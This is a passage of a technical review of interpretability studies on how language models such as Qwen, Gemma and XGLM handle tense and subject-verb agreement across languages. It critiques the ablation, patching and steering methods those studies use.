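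Merullo and colleagues then compared copying a word with transforming it, within English. Their prompts listed coloured objects and asked for the colour of one of them, after a worked example. The two versions of the prompt differed by one capital letter. The model could copy "brown" from the prompt if the example's answer was "silver", but had to change it to "Brown" if the example's answer was "Silver". In the largest BLOOM model, which has 176 billion parameters, removing 24 feed-forward layers cut accuracy by 17% on the copying version and by 73% on the transforming version, to 1%.

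Zhang and colleagues found the same asymmetry between Chinese and English, although here both tasks are in English and neither involves verb endings. The late layers in Qwen may well be needed for "walked", but their experiment can't show that these layers are specific to English or to tense. They could be general machinery for changing a word, which the Chinese prompts happened not to need.

A few common English verbs, such as "put", "cut" and "shut", could separate these explanations because their present and past forms are identical. The model can produce the past tense in "Now I put. Yesterday I also" by copying. Zhang and colleagues used only regular verbs, so they didn't test these. If removing the late feed-forward layers made the model worse at producing "walked" but not "put", the layers would be handling the change of form. If it made the model worse at both, they would be doing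 something more closely tied to tense or to English. The Chinese counterpart would be a task whose answer isn't in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital. A large drop in performance on that task would show that the model also relies on these layers in Chinese when it has to transform the input.

The reversed template, "Yesterday I walked. Now I also", would also be informative, since the model has to remove the ending instead of adding it. Qwen is noticeably worse at this, preferring the present form on 69.4% of prompts and giving it as the top answer on 24.2%. Zhang and colleagues report these success rates but no ablations for this direction.

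*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters have two largely separate sets of copying heads, one that copies exact tokens and one that copies word meanings. In Llama-2-7b, removing the meaning heads damaged the model's ability to translate and to produce synonyms and antonyms, but left its copying of nonsense tokens intact. Removing the token heads did the reverse, and the model began to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to repeat.

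Qwen's copy heads promote translations, synonyms and antonyms, which suggests they are meaning heads. But they also promote words with similar spellings, which fits less well, and they are in layer 21 of 24, whereas Feucht and colleagues found meaning heads concentrated in the early-to-middle layers. If the Qwen heads copy meanings, that would explain why they work in both languages. But they would then be general-purpose heads, and their importance in both languages would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism for verbs in particular.

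### The effect of setting outputs to zero

Zhang and colleagues used zero ablation throughout, which can put the model in an abnormal state. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Removing four consecutive feed-forward layers from a 24-layer model is a large disturbance, so some of the English loss could come from general damage to the model.

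The steady Chinese result eases this worry somewhat, because a model that had stopped working would have failed in Chinese as well. But the English task is more fragile. The model ranks "visit" and "visited" close together, so a small disturbance can swap them. In the one example Zhang and colleagues show in detail, "visited" dropped by a single place, which is enough to count as a failure. The Chinese verb has no second form ranked just below it, so the same disturbance might leave it on top.

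A simple check would be to count an English answer as correct if the top prediction is any form of the right verb. If accuracy by this measure held steady after the ablation, the model would still be copying the verb and failing only to choose the right form. The "visited" example suggests this, since other forms of "visit" and its Chinese translations moved to the top of the predictions.

Mean ablation is the usual alternative, but it would be a poor choice here. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into two parts:

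output on input x = average output + deviation on x

Zero ablation removes a component's whole output, while mean ablation removes only its deviation from the average across prompts. Every English prompt in the main experiment ends in "Yesterday I also", so a signal to use the past tense would be nearly the same on all of them and would be part of the average. Mean ablation over these prompts would leave that signal in place and could make a real past-tense head look useless. A better test would replace a component's output with its output on the reversed prompt, which ends in "Now I also". This would swap the past signal for a present one and keep the model close to its normal state.

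### The past-tense heads and 了

The past-tense heads are also less specific to English than their activity suggests. The tokens they promote most strongly include Chinese verbs with the suffix 了, such as 进行了 ("carried out"). This suffix marks completion, not tense, and can also appear in sentences about the future, but Dahl and Velupillai note that forms of this kind refer to the past by default. In ordinary use, 了 is probably the Chinese marker closest to "-ed".

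Zhang and colleagues found that the outputs of these heads still point towards past-tense words when the input is Chinese, although head 19.4 is rarely active there. Both can be true because the words a head promotes depend on the direction of its output, while its activity depends on the output's size. In Chinese, head 19.4's output seems to have much the same direction but is too small to matter. The heads therefore appear to represent something like "past or completed" in both languages, but the model relies on them more heavily for this task in English.

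The Chinese prompts required little from the heads, because 了 comes after the verb and the experiment looks only at the prediction of the verb itself. Path patching also needs a pair of prompts with different answers, so Zhang and colleagues could run it only in English. The search would therefore have missed any head that handles completed actions only in Chinese.

A Chinese version of the contrast seems possible. One could extend the prompt to include the verb and measure whether the model adds 了 more readily in sentences with "yesterday" than in sentences with "tomorrow". Qwen's vocabulary also has single tokens for some verbs with and without the suffix, so one could compare the two forms directly. If heads 19.4 and 19.5 drove the choice of 了, they would be shared components that the model uses in a language when its grammar calls for them. Gidi and colleagues report a similar pattern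 for agreement, where English resembles more heavily inflected languages mainly in the one present-tense form that it marks.

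## Subject–verb agreement in English and Spanish

English and Spanish both require a verb to agree with its subject in number. Ferrando and Costa-jussà studied how Gemma 2B, an 18-layer model that Google released in 2024, does this in each language. They traced how information about the subject's number passes from the noun to the verb, down to individual neurons, and then tested whether the signal they had found in English would change the verb in Spanish.

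### The sentence pairs

The English pairs come from CausalGym, a public benchmark for interpretability methods. They include the "executive" and "executives" openings from the patching example, which both continue "that embarrassed the manager". The model can't rely on the nearest noun to predict the verb, because "manager" is singular in both. The verbs are present and past forms of "be" and "have".

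For Spanish, Ferrando and Costa-jussà had GPT-4 generate nouns and verbs, discarded any that Gemma splits into several tokens, and built sentences in the same style. For example, "El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante" (the engineer who helped the singer) should be followed by the singular "era" (was), and the plural version, "Los ingenieros que ayudaron al cantante", by "eran" (were).

The English sentences in each pair differ in one word, but the Spanish sentences differ in three, since the article and the verb "helped" also show the subject's number. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, found that these extra cues matter in BERT, an English model from 2018. They reversed the part of BERT's internal vectors that encodes number. When they did this at every position in layer 8, BERT went from choosing the correct verb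 91.7% of the time to choosing the wrong one 84.6% of the time. When they did it only at the subject's position, in the first seven layers, BERT chose the wrong verb nearly every time if no other word showed the subject's number. If another verb also agreed with the subject, as in "The author that admires the teachers", the change had no effect, because BERT had spread the information over several positions. Gemma could also get the subject's number from different words in English and Spanish, even if it handles the number in the same way afterwards.

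### From the noun to the end of the sentence

Ferrando and Costa-jussà first patched the residual stream at each layer and position. In the early layers of the English runs, patching at the subject noun was enough to switch the verb. By the middle layers, the positions of "that" and "embarrassed" also carried some of the information about the subject's number. At layer 13, attention moved this information to the last position, where the model predicts the verb. The feed-forward layers at that position accounted for most of the remaining effect on the verb prediction, especially the one in layer 13 (MLP13).

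They then patched individual heads at the last position. Head 7 of layer 13 (L13H7) had the largest effect, followed by L17H4. Another head in layer 17, L17H7, pushed towards the wrong verb. L17H4 attends mainly to the subject noun, while L13H7 attends broadly across the sentence, which makes sense if several positions hold the subject's number by layer 13.

To separate these total effects from what each component itself adds to the final scores, Ferrando and Costa-jussà used direct logit attribution. Every token in the vocabulary has an output vector u, and the model multiplies the final residual stream by u to get that token's logit. If a component writes the vector f, its direct contribution to the logit difference is, up to the final normalisation:

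direct contribution = f · u(has) − f · u(have)

By this measure, most of the difference comes from the feed-forward layers MLP13 to MLP16, with MLP13 contributing the most. L13H7 therefore seems to act largely through these layers. The head supplies the subject's number, and the layers turn it into scores for particular verbs.

Direct logit attribution can be misleading when used alone. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently erase what earlier heads wrote, so the method credits the earlier heads with effects that never reach the output. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that fit formulas to data, found that circuits built with this method were larger than those found by patching. In Gemma, both methods identify MLP13 as important, so this result is unlikely to be an artefact of either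 one.

### How one neuron promotes both singular and plural verbs

Neuron 2069, one of about 16,000, accounts for most of MLP13's contribution. Positive values raise the scores of "are" and "were" and lower those of singular forms, while negative values raise the scores of "is", "has" and "was" and lower those of plural forms.

A neuron in a standard feed-forward layer couldn't do this. Its activation function cuts off negative values, or nearly so, which means that the neuron can add its output vector to the residual stream but can't subtract it. Gemma uses gated feed-forward layers, in which each neuron takes two readings of the residual stream x and multiplies them:

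neuron value = GELU(g · x) × (w · x)

Here g and w are learned vectors. GELU returns roughly its input when the input is large and positive, and roughly zero when it is large and negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a strongly positive first reading switches the neuron on, and the second reading then determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector.

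For example, suppose g · x is 2, so GELU(g · x) is about 1.95. The neuron's value is then about 2.9 if w · x is 1.5 and about −2.9 if w · x is −1.5. If g · x is −2 instead, the value is close to zero in both cases.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà multiplied L13H7's output by neuron 2069's w to find out where the neuron gets the subject's number. The result was negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones, as required for the neuron to promote the right verb. Several influential neurons in MLP16 showed a similar pattern. The neurons read the whole residual stream, so other components may also affect their values, but L13H7's output by itself pushes neuron 2069 in the right direction.

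Neuron 2069 is less reliable outside English. It promotes the correct forms of the Spanish verbs in the dataset, but the tokens it promotes most when its activation is negative include both the singular verbs "is" and "has" and the plural verbs "continúan" (Spanish for "they continue"), "sembrano" (Italian for "they seem") and "gardent" (French for "they keep"). The neuron therefore seems to push some less common verbs towards the wrong form when the subject is singular. The tokens it promotes most when its activation is positive are all English.

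### One direction for number

Ferrando and Costa-jussà also looked for the number signal in L13H7's output without referring to any neuron. They applied principal component analysis to the head's output vectors, one per sentence. The first principal component is the direction along which these vectors vary most. In both languages, singular and plural sentences separated clearly along this component.

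The analysis uses neither the subject's number nor the model's prediction, so the clean separation can't come from fitting the direction to the answer. The choice of sentences does contribute to it, because number is the main thing that varies systematically in these pairs. On ordinary text, the head's outputs might vary most in some other way. The result shows that L13H7 carries number along one direction in these sentences, but the head may have other functions elsewhere.

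### What Spanish shares and what it adds

The patching results for Spanish look much like those for English. Information about the subject's number reaches the last position at layer 13. Attention heads L13H7 and L17H4 promote the correct verb form, while L17H7 suppresses it. MLP13 has the largest total effect of any feed-forward layer.

The main difference is in the last layer, where MLP17 contributes considerably more in Spanish than in English. Its neuron 1138 responds only to plural subjects. When the subject is singular, L13H7's output makes the neuron's first reading negative, which keeps the neuron off. When the subject is plural, the first reading is positive and the second is negative, so the neuron subtracts its output vector. This promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English, including Spanish "continúan", Italian "avevano", Portuguese "terão" and French "ont".

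"Continúan" and "sembrano" are on the lists for both neurons. When the subject is plural, neuron 2069 lowers their scores and neuron 1138 raises them. Neuron 1138 may therefore be correcting an English bias in the earlier layer, although Ferrando and Costa-jussà did not test this. The model appears to use the same number signal in English and Spanish but convert it into words somewhat differently.

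Even this conversion is partly shared across languages. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a feature that promotes plural verbs, and its 100 most promoted tokens include Portuguese "são", French "sont" and Italian "hanno". Unlike neuron 2069, this feature correctly promotes the foreign plurals.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà call the two circuits highly consistent, but they give no overlap score and don't test how well either circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on its own. They base their comparison on the similarity of the two sets of patching results. Some heads matter for almost any task, so this similarity alone would be fairly weak evidence of a shared mechanism for agreement.

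### Changing Spanish verbs with the English direction

The main causal test was to steer the model, which means adding a chosen vector to its activations while it runs. Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the first principal component of L13H7's outputs on English sentences and applied it to the same head on Spanish ones, at the last position:

new output of L13H7 = original output ± α × d(English)

The number α sets the strength of the intervention. Adding the direction to Spanish sentences with singular subjects made the model prefer the plural verb, and subtracting it from sentences with plural subjects made the model prefer the singular verb.

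These preferences are between the two verb forms, which may not be the model's top predictions. In one example, the ten most likely tokens before steering included the singular verbs "era", "es" and "fue", behind common words such as "se", "de" and "en". After steering, the plural verbs "son" and "eran" replaced all three, and most of the other words remained. The steering direction came entirely from English sentences, but it changed the number of the Spanish verbs without pushing the model towards "are" or "were".

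The English direction's consistent effect on Spanish verbs is stronger evidence of sharing than the overlap in components. L13H7 could matter in both languages even if it wrote number along unrelated directions, but then the English direction would have had no consistent effect in Spanish. The later components must therefore respond to this direction in Spanish much as they do in English. The test also shows that the direction affects the model's predictions, which the separation of singular and plural sentences could not show.

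Steering at L13H7 doesn't test the earlier part of the circuit, including how the head obtains the subject's number in each language. It also doesn't show which later components produce the change. Switching off neuron 2069 during steering would show how much of the effect passes through it.

### How hard the test pushes

The steering strength matters because a large enough push might change the verb even if the model's own signal along that direction is weak. In the conference version of the study, Ferrando and Costa-jussà calculated the direction from 50 English examples and scaled it to the length of the head's whole output. In a longer version, they chose α on a separate validation set. Neither method bases the steering strength on the difference the model itself produces between singular and plural sentences.

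A direction trained to have a large effect can change a model's output more than the model's own signal does. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) trained a direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B to change the model's judgement of film reviews. Copying only the part of the final state along that direction from one review to another changed the output about three times as much as copying the whole state. The Gemma direction avoids this problem because it comes from principal component analysis, which ignores the effect on the output, but the choice of α could still exaggerate the result. A stricter test would replace each Spanish sentence's value along the English direction with its partner's. Boguraev and colleagues used this kind of replacement in their fifteen-language study, although they trained their directions.

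Ferrando and Costa-jussà also report no comparison with random directions of the same size. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, made this comparison in seventeen languages with XGLM-1.7B, a multilingual model from 2021. For each language, Rahbar trained a classifier to distinguish correct from incorrect agreement and used its weights as a steering direction. When applied to another language, the direction strengthened the model's preference for the correct sentence over the incorrect one by an average of 2.85 nats more than random directions did, which multiplies the ratio of the two sentences' probabilities by about 17. When applied to the language it was trained on, the direction had an advantage of 6.21 nats over random directions, or a factor of about 500.

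Steering across languages therefore works better than steering in a random direction, but in XGLM it works much less well than steering within one language. Ferrando and Costa-jussà don't report an experiment that steers with a Spanish direction, so it isn't clear whether Gemma shows the same gap. The two experiments also test different things, because Rahbar's directions represent correct agreement rather than plural number. Even this is uncertain for four of the languages, because their classifiers did no better than chance on new sentences. The directions from those four languages still worked better on average than random ones when applied to other languages.

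Directions for other grammatical rules don't always transfer between languages. *Mandarin Wh-Indefinites Follow Nonveridicality in Multilingual LLMs, Unlike English any* found that removing the English direction for "any" weakened the effect of negation on 什么 in only four of 11 models. But "any" and 什么 follow different rules, whereas English and Spanish make the same distinction between singular and plural.

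### Other Gemma models and other verbs

Ferrando and Costa-jussà repeated the patching on Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B. One head in each model, L22H6 in Gemma 7B and L19H3 in Gemma 2 2B, has a role like that of L13H7. In both models, the first principal component of the head's outputs again separated singular from plural subjects in English and Spanish.

They report steering only for Gemma 2 2B, where it was less effective. The English direction flipped the verb in Spanish sentences with plural subjects. With singular subjects, it weakened the model's preference for the singular verb but did not reverse it. Other heads may carry more of the number signal in this model, or the steering strength may have been too low.

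The three models come from one developer and have closely related designs, so the replications don't show that other model families work the same way. English and Spanish are also related European languages that both mark number on nouns and verbs, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà caution that the shared direction may not extend to more distant languages. Gidi and colleagues later looked for shared agreement heads in 29 languages and five model families.

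The choice of verbs may matter just as much. "Be" and "have" are among the most common English verbs and have irregular forms, so Gemma may have learned pairs such as "is" and "are" individually. Most Spanish verbs follow regular patterns, such as adding "-n" to the singular in the present tense. Many of their forms also take more than one token, which would exclude them from this experiment. The two neurons' opposite effects on "continúan" suggest that less common verbs depend more on MLP17. Steering sentences that call for "continúa" or "continúan" would test whether the English direction also controls those forms.

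## Verb conjugation in 29 languages

English and Spanish are related, and both mark number on the verb. Either fact could explain why their circuits in Gemma match. Gidi and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in August 2026 by comparing agreement heads across 29 languages, including some whose verbs never change with the subject. They conclude that models share heads mainly when two languages require the same grammatical operation, in this case making the verb agree with its subject, and that which languages are involved matters less.

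### Languages, models and prompts

In 24 of the languages, the present-tense verb changes with the subject's person or number. Gidi and colleagues call these conjugating languages. In Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish the verb stays the same. English is in between, because only the third person singular has its own form:

| Subject | English | Spanish | Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | speak | hablo | talar |
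| you (singular) | speak | hablas | talar |
| he or she | speaks | habla | talar |
| we | speak | hablamos | talar |
| they | speak | hablan | talar |

They tested four contrasts: I/you, I/he, we/they and he/they. The English verb changes only in the two that involve "he".

The English prompts read "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: He", and the model should continue with "speaks". Every other language has its own version of this template. Gidi and colleagues chose the wording because it gave the correct form the highest probability in early trials. The prompts always include the pronoun, even in languages such as Spanish, where speakers usually leave it out.

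Gidi and colleagues then filtered the prompts. In conjugating languages, they kept a prompt only if the two forms of the verb differed only in their last token. In every language, the model also had to produce the right form. They analyzed a language for a given model if at least 50 prompts remained. Irish, Persian, Slovenian, Ukrainian and Welsh dropped out entirely. An average of about 1,500 prompts remained per language and model, and they patched 50 for each contrast.

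The six models, released between 2022 and 2024, were BLOOM-7B1, Gemma 2 9B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. Each has between about 670 and 1,024 attention heads. Gidi and colleagues patched the heads one at a time from the clean prompt into the corrupted one, which gave a map of importance scores for each language. They then correlated the maps for pairs of languages, always within the same model, contrast and patching direction.

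### Two measures of a head's importance

Minimal-pair recovery is the normalised score from the "has" and "have" example, applied to two forms of a verb. It measures how much of the gap between the clean and corrupted prompts a patch closes. Target-logit recovery is simpler:

target-logit recovery = patched logit of the right form − corrupted logit of the right form

The two can disagree. In this invented Spanish example, the clean prompt ends in "Tú" (you) and calls for "comes" (you eat), while the corrupted prompt ends in "Yo" (I) and calls for "como" (I eat):

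| Run | Logit of "comes" | Logit of "como" | Minimal-pair recovery | Target-logit recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15 | 11 | | |
| Corrupted | 10 | 14 | | |
| Head A patched | 11 | 13 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Head B patched | 12 | 16 | 0 | 2 |
| Head C patched | 10 | 12 | 0.25 | 0 |

The logit difference between the two verb forms is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. Patching head A raises the difference from −4 to −2, which closes a quarter of the gap. Patching head B raises both logits equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between the forms, even though it has the highest target-logit recovery. Patching head C only lowers the logit of the wrong form, which target-logit recovery doesn't measure.

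Heimersheim and Nanda call the score of a single answer a somewhat unprincipled metric, although it tends to work in practice. It can pick out components that raise the scores of many tokens at once, as head B does. Gidi and colleagues needed it because minimal-pair recovery requires two different verb forms, and Swedish uses "talar" after both "jag" (I) and "han" (he), which leaves no gap to close. "Talar" might still score 14.0 after "han" and 13.6 after "jag", and a patch that raises 13.6 to 13.8 has a target-logit recovery of 0.2. In Swedish, then, the metric measures how much the pronoun changes the likelihood of the same word rather than verb agreement.

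### Similarity among conjugating languages

With minimal-pair recovery, the maps of two conjugating languages had an average correlation of 0.59. The averages were positive for every contrast and in both directions:

| Contrast | Patching towards the second subject | Patching towards the first |
|---|---|---|
| I / you | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| I / he | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| we / they | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| he / they | 0.54 | 0.56 |

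Gidi and colleagues also report that the similarity extends beyond a few closely related pairs. Four of the 24 languages (Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian and Turkish) are not Indo-European. The positive correlations were most consistent in Gemma, Mistral and Qwen, and less so in BLOOM and the Llama models.

A correlation of 0.59 means one language's map accounts for about a third of the variation in the other's. The standard deviation is 0.32, so many comparisons fall below 0.3 and many are close to 1. Going by the averages in the table, the choice of contrast and direction explains only about 4% of this spread. The rest must come from differences between models and between languages, and from noise.

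Noise could be a large part of it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that a component's importance in GPT-2 small varies from one input to the next even with exact patching, so an average over 50 prompts is only an estimate. Noise of this kind lowers the correlation between two languages even if their circuits are identical. A standard formula from statistics gives the approximate size of the effect:

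observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

Here r₁ is the correlation between two maps of the first language made from separate samples of prompts, and r₂ is the same for the second language. If both were 0.74, an observed correlation of 0.59 would imply a true correlation of about 0.8.

Gidi and colleagues don't report r₁ and r₂, though they had enough prompts to estimate them in most cases. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) made this kind of check in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They split the sentences for each of 67 English grammatical phenomena in half and found the most responsive 1% of units in each half. The two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon.

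The average correlation of 0.59 also isn't compared with another task, so it isn't clear how much of it comes from general-purpose heads. A useful baseline would be the correlation, within a single language, between verb agreement and another task with two competing answers, such as choosing between "he" and "she".

Similarity among the conjugating languages was lower and more variable when measured by target-logit recovery. Gidi and colleagues infer that models share the machinery for choosing between verb forms across languages more than the machinery for predicting the right form in general. That may be true, but heads like B would produce the same result, because they add effects that are unrelated to agreement and could easily differ between languages.

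### Languages that do not conjugate

The comparison with Chinese and the Scandinavian languages uses target-logit recovery throughout. In every model family, two conjugating languages resembled each other much more than either resembled a non-conjugating one. The four non-conjugating languages didn't resemble each other much either. Gidi and colleagues take this as evidence that the similarity among conjugating languages isn't just a general pattern of word prediction.

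The low similarity within the non-conjugating group is odd, however. Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, which make up three of the group's six pairs, are so close that their speakers can often understand one another. One would expect a model to process them similarly regardless of how it handles conjugation.

The most likely explanation is that the maps for these languages are mostly noise. Replacing "jag" with "han" should hardly change the score of "talar", so heads have little to restore. If two Swedish maps from separate samples correlated at only 0.2, and two Spanish ones at 0.74, a true correlation of 0.8 between the languages would be measured as about 0.3. Low similarity to Swedish would then be weak evidence that Swedish uses different heads.

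Another problem is that the Chinese prompts leave out the word "conjugation". Their template reads 动词…(现在时), which means "verb … (present tense)", whereas the Scandinavian templates refer to the verb's inflection. Some of the difference between Chinese and the conjugating languages could therefore come from the wording.

### English as the intermediate case

English provides a better test because the need for agreement varies within a single language. The English maps were closer to those of the conjugating languages in third person singular contexts than in contexts where the verb doesn't change. All six models showed this shift, which was largest in Gemma 2 9B and BLOOM-7B1 and smallest in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

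English vocabulary, spelling and the amount of English in the training data are the same in both conditions, so they can't explain the shift. It also doesn't seem to be explained by contrasts with "he" producing more similar maps in general. Among conjugating languages, the two contrasts that involve "he" and the two that don't both average 0.59 with minimal-pair recovery.

Signal strength is still a problem, though. Changing "I" to "he" changes the English verb from "speak" to "speaks", which produces a large effect that patching can trace, but changing "I" to "you" leaves the verb as "speak". Patching maps from the second change will be noisier, and noise alone would make them less similar to the maps for Spanish or Finnish.

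Patching can also miss heads that the model uses. A model that writes "I speak" still has to avoid writing "I speaks", so it may check the subject's person and number whether or not the verb needs an ending. Patching between "I" and "you" can't reveal that check, because its outcome is the same for both. The English shift could mean that the model uses the shared heads only when the verb needs an ending, or equally that it uses them every time and the experiment detects them only when the answer changes.

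Ablating the heads that English shares with Spanish in the I/he contrast could distinguish these explanations. If the model then started to produce "I speaks" or "you speaks", those heads must also contribute when the verb takes no ending. If it only got worse at producing "he speaks", Gidi and colleagues' account would look much stronger.

Even if sharing depends on the operation, the language can matter too. Boguraev and colleagues found that their agreement interventions transferred better between grammatically similar languages, although every language in that test had number agreement. The languages in the 29-language study would allow a direct comparison of the two factors, because Icelandic conjugates its verbs but its close relative Norwegian doesn't. If the operation matters more, Icelandic should resemble Turkish more than it resembles Norwegian. Gidi and colleagues report averages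 for whole groups, which can't show whether it does.

### What the heads attend to

Gidi and colleagues also examined where the 20 most important heads attend when the model is about to produce the last token of the verb. They divided the prompt into the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else. The infinitive's share below is what remains after the other two:

| Heads | Pronoun | Infinitive | Everything else |
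|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugating languages, minimal-pair recovery | 0.288 | 0.023 | 0.689 |
| Conjugating languages, target-logit recovery | 0.291 | 0.024 | 0.685 |
| Non-conjugating languages, target-logit recovery | 0.177 | 0.061 | 0.762 |

The heads attend more to the pronoun in languages where the pronoun determines the verb form. In the other languages, they attend more than twice as much to the infinitive. This makes sense if the model is largely copying the verb, which in Chinese is identical to the form in the prompt.

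If verbs split into several tokens more often in one group of languages than in the other, the difference could change the pronoun's share. When the verb is a single token, such as "como", the model predicts it at the pronoun's position, so a head that attends to its own position counts as attending to the pronoun. When the verb is split, as "meto" is, the model predicts the ending one position later, at "met".

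This layout also makes the task unusually easy for attention. In the Gemma experiment with English and Spanish, a relative clause separated the subject from the verb, so attention heads had to carry the subject's number across several words. In the conjugation prompts, the subject is right next to the verb, and for "como" the information is already at the position where the model needs it.

Gidi and colleagues took the heads that ranked in the top 20 for both languages in a pair and compared each head's three shares between the two languages. The average similarity was about 0.93 with either recovery measure. They conclude that the shared heads do similar work in each language.

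With only three categories, however, almost any two profiles look alike. Gidi and colleagues describe a stark contrast between the average profiles of the conjugating and non-conjugating languages, yet those profiles have a cosine similarity of 0.98 and a correlation of 0.97. Averages are smoother than individual heads, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with 0.93. But they show that two profiles can score high on this scale and still differ in a way that Gidi and colleagues consider important. Comparing two different heads in the same language would show how much of the 0.93 is specific to shared heads.

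Finer categories would also help. About 69% of the attention goes to "everything else", which covers the template's wording, the start of the verb and the first token of the prompt, where many heads attend by default. A head that reads the word "present" and one that reads "met" therefore have the same role under this scheme.

### Model size, accuracy and instruction tuning

Gidi and colleagues used a subset of 16 languages to test whether better or larger models share more circuitry across languages. They compared five sizes of BLOOM (560 million to 7.1 billion parameters), three of Qwen2, two of Gemma 2, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Circuit similarity between languages rose with model size in some families and stayed nearly flat in others.

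Accuracy on the conjugation task didn't reliably predict similarity either. Languages with equal accuracy could differ noticeably in how much their maps resembled those of other languages. Patching used only prompts that the model had completed correctly, which probably weakens any relationship between accuracy and similarity.

Training five base models to follow instructions changed the similarity only slightly, increasing it in some cases and decreasing it in others, so the pattern seems to come from the original training on text. In BLOOM-1.7B, similarity tended to increase during that original training.

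These checks make it unlikely that the main result is a by-product of model quality. They all use the same prompt template, so they can't test whether the template itself produces the similarity.

### A prompt that names the task

The template resembles a line from a grammar book. Models were probably trained on many conjugation tables, and the heads that complete a table may not be the ones that make verbs agree in ordinary text. Gidi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not generalise to natural sentences.

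In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 English agreement sentences in GPT-2 small. The sentences used different templates, such as a subject followed by "next to the" and another noun, or by a relative clause. The circuits fell into two groups according to template. Circuits in the same group overlapped substantially, but there was almost no overlap between the groups, even though the language and the task were the same throughout.

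Giving a model a written instruction instead of examples can also change which heads it uses. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, presented the same tasks to models in both ways. In Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models in the conjugation study, the two methods shared 7 of their top 20 heads. Random choice would give fewer than one, so the overlap is more than chance, but most of the heads differed.

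*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) found a similar gap in behaviour between asking a model about language and measuring the probabilities it assigns to words and sentences. The two didn't always give the same results, and they agreed less as the questions became more indirect. The conjugation prompts don't ask for a judgement, so this evidence applies to them less directly.

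The common template could make conjugating languages look more alike than they are, because the models fill in the same kind of table for each one. It could also exaggerate how much these languages differ from Swedish. Swedish grammars have little reason to list a verb's form for each pronoun, so the Swedish prompt is probably much less familiar to the models than the Spanish one.

Running conjugation prompts and ordinary sentences through the same model would be a partial test. If the heads that carry the subject's number in ordinary sentences also ranked near the top of the conjugation maps for the he/they contrast, the model would probably be using its usual agreement mechanism for the artificial prompts.

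### Signs and feed-forward layers

Gidi and colleagues dropped the signs of the importance scores, which let them compare where the important heads are but can hide large differences between languages. Suppose four heads score 0.5, −0.4, 0 and 0 in one language and 0.5, 0.4, 0 and 0 in another. The second head hinders the right answer in the first language and helps it in the second. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.23 with the signs and 1 without them.

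How often this happens in the six models is unclear. In Gemma 2B, the head that pushes towards the wrong verb does so in both English and Spanish, so the signs may often agree across languages. Correlating the signed maps as well would show whether the average correlation stays near 0.59.

Cosine similarity gave much the same results as the Pearson correlation. Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the heads, was noisier. Most heads score near zero, so their order is largely arbitrary. This suggests that the similarity comes mainly from a small number of strong heads.

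Studying only attention heads probably biases the results towards shared circuits. In the earlier experiments on Qwen and Gemma 2B, the clearest differences between languages were in the feed-forward layers. Gidi and colleagues note that these layers may read, transform or amplify the signal the heads deliver. Two languages could therefore have identical maps of attention heads and still use different neurons to turn "third person singular" into a verb ending.

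## Whether grammatically similar languages share more

Gidi and colleagues mapped the attention heads that carry information about the subject, but this doesn't show which parts of the residual stream hold that information. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, had already found some shared parts in a few European languages. In 2026, two larger studies found that languages share more when their grammars are more alike. Both studies face the difficulty that languages with similar grammars usually have similar words as well.

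### Agreement neurons in two kinds of model

Mueller and colleagues used sentence openings such as "The doctor near the cars", which calls for "observes". They patched one neuron at a time from the plural version, "The doctors near the cars", into the singular one and measured the change in a ratio r:

r = probability of "observe" / probability of "observes"

effect of the neuron = (r after − r before) / r before

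If r rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the neuron's effect is 0.5. These "neurons" appear to be single entries of the residual stream, not units inside a feed-forward layer. The smaller models in the study have 12 layers and 9,984 neurons, which equals 13 vectors of 768 entries, one for the input and one for each layer.

Mueller and colleagues compared two multilingual models. XGLM (564 million parameters) is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each token from the ones before it, as GPT-2 and Gemma do. Multilingual BERT (110 million) is a masked model, which fills in a blank using the words on both sides. For each language and type of sentence, they took the 30 neurons with the largest effects, then counted how many each pair of languages shared.

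The overlap between languages was above chance for every type of sentence in XGLM, but rarely in multilingual BERT. Even in XGLM, two types of sentence in one language shared far more neurons than two languages did, so most of the agreement neurons were used for only one language.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that models trained to predict text from left to right may represent sentence structure differently from models trained to fill in blanks. Their comparison can't establish this, because it includes only one multilingual model of each kind, and XGLM is five times as large as the other model.

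English overlapped most with French, although it is more closely related to German and Dutch. Mueller and colleagues point out that English and French share a lot of vocabulary and usually put subject, verb and object in the same order. Vocabulary also seems to matter within English, since some of the top 30 neurons changed when the researchers replaced the nouns and verbs with shorter, more common ones but kept the grammar the same.

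### From neurons to directions

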